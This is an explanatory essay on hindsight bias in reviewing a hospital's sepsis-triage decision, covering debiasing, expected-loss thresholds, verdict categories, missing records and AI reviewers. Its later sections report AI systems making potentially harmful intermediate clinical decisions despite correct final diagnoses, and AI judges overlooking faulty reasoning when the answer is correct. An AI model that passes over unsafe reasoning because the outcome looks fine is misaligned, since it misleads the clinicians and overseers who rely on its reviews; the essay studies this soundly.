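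In their main study, Chen and colleagues took the median of three independent ratings of each decision and sent decisions with wide disagreement to a senior physician. They also sent a random tenth of the other decisions, to check for problems this rule had missed. The hospital could copy both practices. Choosing more experienced reviewers may reduce hindsight bias less than expected. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis linked expertise to weaker hindsight bias, while a later and larger one found no relation.

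### Revealing the outcome

Suppose the three reviewers put the chance of sepsis at 5%, 8% and 15%. The first two say the nurse's acceptance was reasonable, and the third would have phoned a doctor because of the fever. The editor then tells them the patient died.

The first reviewer now raises the estimate from 5% to 20%, and writes that the heart rate of 104 was a warning. But the heart rate was in the file all along, and the reviewer had passed over it. The only new information is the outcome, so the original 5% should stand as the judgment of the decision. A revision would be justified if the reviewer had first misread the temperature as 36.9 °C, because that would be a mistake about what the nurse could see.

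A written change of mind can also be useful evidence about the tool. If the post-mortem suggests that the infection was well advanced by 02:14, whoever investigates the tool should examine why the score was so low.

Learning the outcome may also change how confident reviewers are, even when their verdict stays the same. In focus groups run by Hadjioannou and colleagues, doctors became less sure of their preferred plans when the outcome wasn't what they had expected. Those who heard that nothing bad had happened viewed the original plan much more favourably. A review form should therefore record reviewers' confidence as well as any change in their verdict.

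### Considering other outcomes

Some reviewers will know about the death from the start. The usual advice is to consider how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which clinicians who knew the correct diagnosis had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that listing more reasons worked less well than listing fewer. They gave 79 students the passage about the British and the Gurkhas, told most of them who had won, and asked some to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone then estimated how likely the actual winner's victory had been, as if they hadn't known the ending.

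| What the students did | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| Never learned the ending | 48.3% |
| Learned the ending, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Learned the ending, listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Learned the ending, listed ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Listing ten alternatives backfired. Students found it hard and most likely concluded that there weren't many. When students listed two, the estimate fell by about four points, which was not significantly different from listing nothing. With only about 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

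*Debiasing the hindsight bias* gave the explanation some support. In the study, people listed either four or twelve ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge.

Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives. In the hospital case, a reviewer might write that the fever could have come from flu, or that a patient with the same readings could have recovered on routine care. Writing "If the nurse had called a doctor, the patient would have lived" is riskier. It also imagines a different outcome, but it gives a simple explanation for the death, and such thoughts can strengthen hindsight bias.

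### Comparing decisions that ended well

The reviewers should now look at other patients with similar readings and scores. If nurses accepted routine care for 190 of 200 such patients, the claim that any competent nurse would have called a doctor doesn't match practice on this ward. Those 190 decisions could all have been wrong, but then the hospital has a problem with its training or protocol that disciplining one nurse wouldn't fix.

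An AI system can reach a good outcome despite making bad decisions along the way. Chen and colleagues studied replays of cardiology admissions in which an AI system had reached an acceptable final diagnosis. By physicians' ratings, 55.2% of these replays (plus or minus about 12 percentage points) included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figures for two other collections of cases were 76.2% and 39.6%. The systems were working on old records, so no patient was at risk.

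The physicians knew each patient's final diagnosis when they rated the decisions, so hindsight may have raised these percentages. They were told to consider only the evidence available at each checkpoint, but Fischhoff's students had similar instructions and couldn't fully follow them.

### Was 4% low enough for routine care?

The reviewers must also decide whether 4% justified routine care, which depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Doctors have used the following reasoning since the 1970s.

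Suppose a false alarm costs one unit, in unnecessary tests and a doctor's time, and a missed sepsis costs 20. If the chance of sepsis is *p*, routine care costs 20*p* on average, and raising the alarm costs 1 − *p*. The two are equal when

20*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

At a 4% probability of sepsis, routine care has an expected loss of 0.80 and an alarm has an expected loss of 0.96, so routine care is the better choice. If a missed case of sepsis counts as a loss of 30 units instead of 20, the threshold for an alarm falls to 1/31, or about 3.2%. Routine care at 4% then has an expected loss of 1.20, and the alarm is better.

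| Cost of a missed sepsis, in false alarms | Threshold for acting | Routine care at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Consistent |
| 20 | 4.8% | Consistent |
| 30 | 3.2% | Not consistent |

The record shows an alarm threshold of 10%, which makes sense only if a missed sepsis is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the safety committee's minutes from January give a ratio of 20, which implies a threshold of about 5%. The committee then set the alarm too high for its own values, but this made no difference to this patient, whose 4% risk was below both thresholds. If the ratio in the minutes is 30, the threshold should have been about 3%, and the alarm should have sounded. The nurse still followed the rule in force, so whoever turned a ratio of 30 into a threshold of 10% is responsible.

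If the hospital had recorded neither a threshold nor a ratio, the reviewers would have to choose one, knowing that the patient died. They could easily defend either 20 or 30, but the decision would pass under only one of them, and a missed sepsis would probably seem worse to the reviewers just after they had read about one.

The report can at least make the choice of ratio visible. At a 4% probability of sepsis, the two options have equal expected harm when a missed sepsis is 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The report could say that routine care was reasonable if the ratio is below 24 and unreasonable if it is above. The editor could also ask clinicians who know nothing about the case to name a ratio.

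All of this assumes that the 4% score is accurate. If the tool's scores are badly calibrated, or the missing lactate value would have changed this one, the error may be in the score rather than the threshold.

### Four verdicts

A review works better with four possible verdicts than with only "at fault" and "not at fault", which group very different situations together.

| Verdict | What it means | How it could arise in the triage case |
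|---|---|---|
| Sound decision, bad outcome | The choice was reasonable given the information and standard of the time | The nurse saw 4% and an alert patient, followed the protocol and planned a recheck |
| Poor decision | Someone ignored available information or departed from the standard without good reason | The score was 12%, the alarm sounded, and the nurse dismissed it without looking at the patient |
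| Poor policy | The decision followed a rule or design that was unreasonable when the hospital or vendor adopted it | The committee valued a missed sepsis at 30 false alarms but set the alarm at 10% |
| Record insufficient | The surviving evidence can't settle the question | Only "0.04, routine, accepted, ward3" remains |

A single review can cover several decisions and reach a separate verdict on each. In the invented record, the nurse's acceptance looks sound, though one reviewer disagreed. The choice to use a screen that hid the missing lactate looks like poor policy, and the vendor and the hospital will have to work out which of them made it. The reviewers also need to judge separately whether anyone carried out the recheck at 04:00.

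"Poor policy" is easy to overlook, partly because the nurse is easier to picture than a configuration file. According to Roese and Vohs, people's first explanation tends to involve what some individual did.

A finding of "record insufficient" means that the reviewers couldn't judge the decision from the record, so it shouldn't be treated as an acquittal. It should come with a list of what was missing and who was responsible for keeping it.

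Reviewers should also state in their verdict what should have happened instead. When Chen and colleagues told AI systems only that a decision had been rejected, the systems corrected the error at the next checkpoint in 24.8% of cases. When the systems were also given an explanation of the problem and the right action, they did so in 73.6%. But new and unrelated safety problems followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. If the hospital changes its tool because of this review, it should check the tool's later decisions, including those unrelated to lactate.

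### What a missing record implies

Courts have long been willing to hold missing evidence against the person who should have produced it. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

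Modern courts are more cautious when electronic records are missing, because such records are easy to lose by accident. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps, and can't replace what it lost. A judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it, and even gross carelessness doesn't meet that standard.

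The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is tougher in one respect. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it wouldn't cover a tool already in use in the hospital on that date unless the vendor later modified it substantially.

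The hospital's reviewers aren't a court, but they can ask how much a missing record should shift their opinion. That depends mostly on how often records go missing innocently. Take 1,000 decisions, of which 100 would embarrass the hospital, and suppose that somebody deliberately deletes 20 of those 100 records. If faults then destroy 2% of the remaining records, they take about 2 of the other embarrassing ones and 18 of the harmless ones. Of the 40 missing records, 22 were embarrassing:

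22 / 40 = 55%

If faults destroy 30% of the remaining records, 24 embarrassing and 270 harmless, the share of missing records that are embarrassing falls to 44 / 314, or 14%, which is only slightly above the 10% the reviewers started with. A hospital with terrible record-keeping would therefore benefit from it, which is a good reason to treat poor record-keeping as a separate failing.

Reviewers can learn more from which entries are missing than from the fact that some are. If every entry from 02:00 to 02:30 is missing on all wards and the outage log shows a full disk, the cause was probably innocent. If only entry 9021 is missing, and it disappeared on 6 March, the reviewers should find out who had access. They should be just as careful in interpreting a failed hash check, since a software update can make an unaltered record fail.

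A reviewer should also draw an adverse inference from a missing log only against a party who had the power to keep or delete it. The nurse had no such power, so the log's absence can't count against the nurse, who has, if anything, lost the best evidence in their favour.

### AI systems as reviewers

The hospital can't have people review 3.5 million scores a year, so it will be tempted to use an AI model instead. Early results were alarming. *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) gave language models pairs of medical cases designed to trigger well-known biases. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4, which is now long out of date, called a treatment inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well.

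Newer models did much better on a different test. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely various everyday events were to follow from a situation. Some prompts revealed what had happened and told the model to ignore it. With these prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the event slightly less likely than they had without knowing the outcome, the reverse of hindsight bias. Jhang could not identify the reason. One possibility is that the models had seen these public questions in training.

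Without the instruction, estimates were 3.93 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 points higher for one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both differences are below five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Estimating the chance of an everyday event is also much simpler than judging medical care, and Jhang cites another 2026 study, on clinical timelines, whose results were consistent with hindsight bias in language models.

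Chen and colleagues' results are closer to the hospital's problem. Their AI judge was given the final diagnosis and four rules against hindsight. It had to use only the evidence available at the time, accept any defensible alternative, not penalize a missed diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support, and find serious harm only where there was a credible consequence for that patient. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, and physicians rated 23.5% potentially unsafe. The kappa between them was 0.21. The physicians also knew the diagnosis, so knowledge of the outcome can't by itself explain the gap. The judge was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might come closer to the physicians' ratings.

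A judge this strict could still be useful for flagging decisions for people to review, provided that people also check some of those it passes. Another weakness of AI judges is outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a known tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct.

AI reviewers have one large advantage, because the hospital can start a fresh copy that has no information about the death. It can also run the same file a hundred times with the outcome and a hundred times without it, and measure how much including the outcome changes the verdict. A human who reviewed the file both ways would remember the first attempt.

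The fresh copy must not be able to look up the outcome. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) describes models that had to predict which drug targets would succeed. Their search results often included a record of the clinical trial they were supposed to predict, registered after the decision date. Filtering the evidence by date removes these records, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tried to remove an AI fact-checker's knowledge of outcomes but could not show that it had fully succeeded, because most of the claims were older than the model's training data. A single hospital death is unlikely to be in any training data, but to review a famous accident, the hospital would need a model whose training ended before the accident happened.

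### When everyone knows the outcome

Blind review can be impractical when the outcome is public. If the death has been on the local news, every doctor in the city may know about it. The hospital could use reviewers from another region and remove names, dates and places from the file. After the first judgment, it should ask each reviewer whether they recognised the case. Some will have, and the hospital can report their judgments separately.

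Even if all the reviewers recognise the case, much of the procedure still works. They can still use the threshold from January, the inputs as they stood at 02:14 and the comparison with other patients, and each can still write a judgment before discussing it with the others. But they can no longer be sure that the death didn't influence them, and the report should say so.

Familiarity causes a similar problem inside the hospital. In *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024) warn that instructors who repeatedly run the same simulated emergency may judge trainees too harshly, because they know the ending and struggle to remember how the case first looked. They base this on experience and earlier research and did not test it. A risk manager who has spent a year on the sepsis case is in much the same position, and would be better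 suited to the role of editor than reviewer.

### Candour and blame

Staff may also fear that an honest record will be used against them. The nurse typed "Alert, drinking. Recheck 04:00", which helps their case. Another nurse might have typed "Looks unwell but ward too busy to chase". That note would be more useful to anyone trying to prevent the next death, but much riskier for the nurse who wrote it.

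Meguerdichian and colleagues write that honest discussion depends on psychological safety, a shared belief that people can speak up without fear of retribution. Hindsight bias can weaken that belief. Roese and Vohs point out that when managers blame staff for outcomes that look obvious only afterwards, staff may become wary of trying anything new.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers should help with this, because it makes an unfair verdict less likely. The hospital could also keep the safety review separate from any disciplinary process, with different people and files. Similarly, a 2005 US law keeps many of the reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations from being used in lawsuits. The law doesn't protect the original medical record, so a nurse's note from 02:14 could still be used in court.

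A hospital can promise its nurses that reviewers will read a candid note alongside that night's staffing level, screen and threshold, and will judge it before they know how the patient did, though it cannot honestly promise that the note will never hurt the nurse who wrote it.
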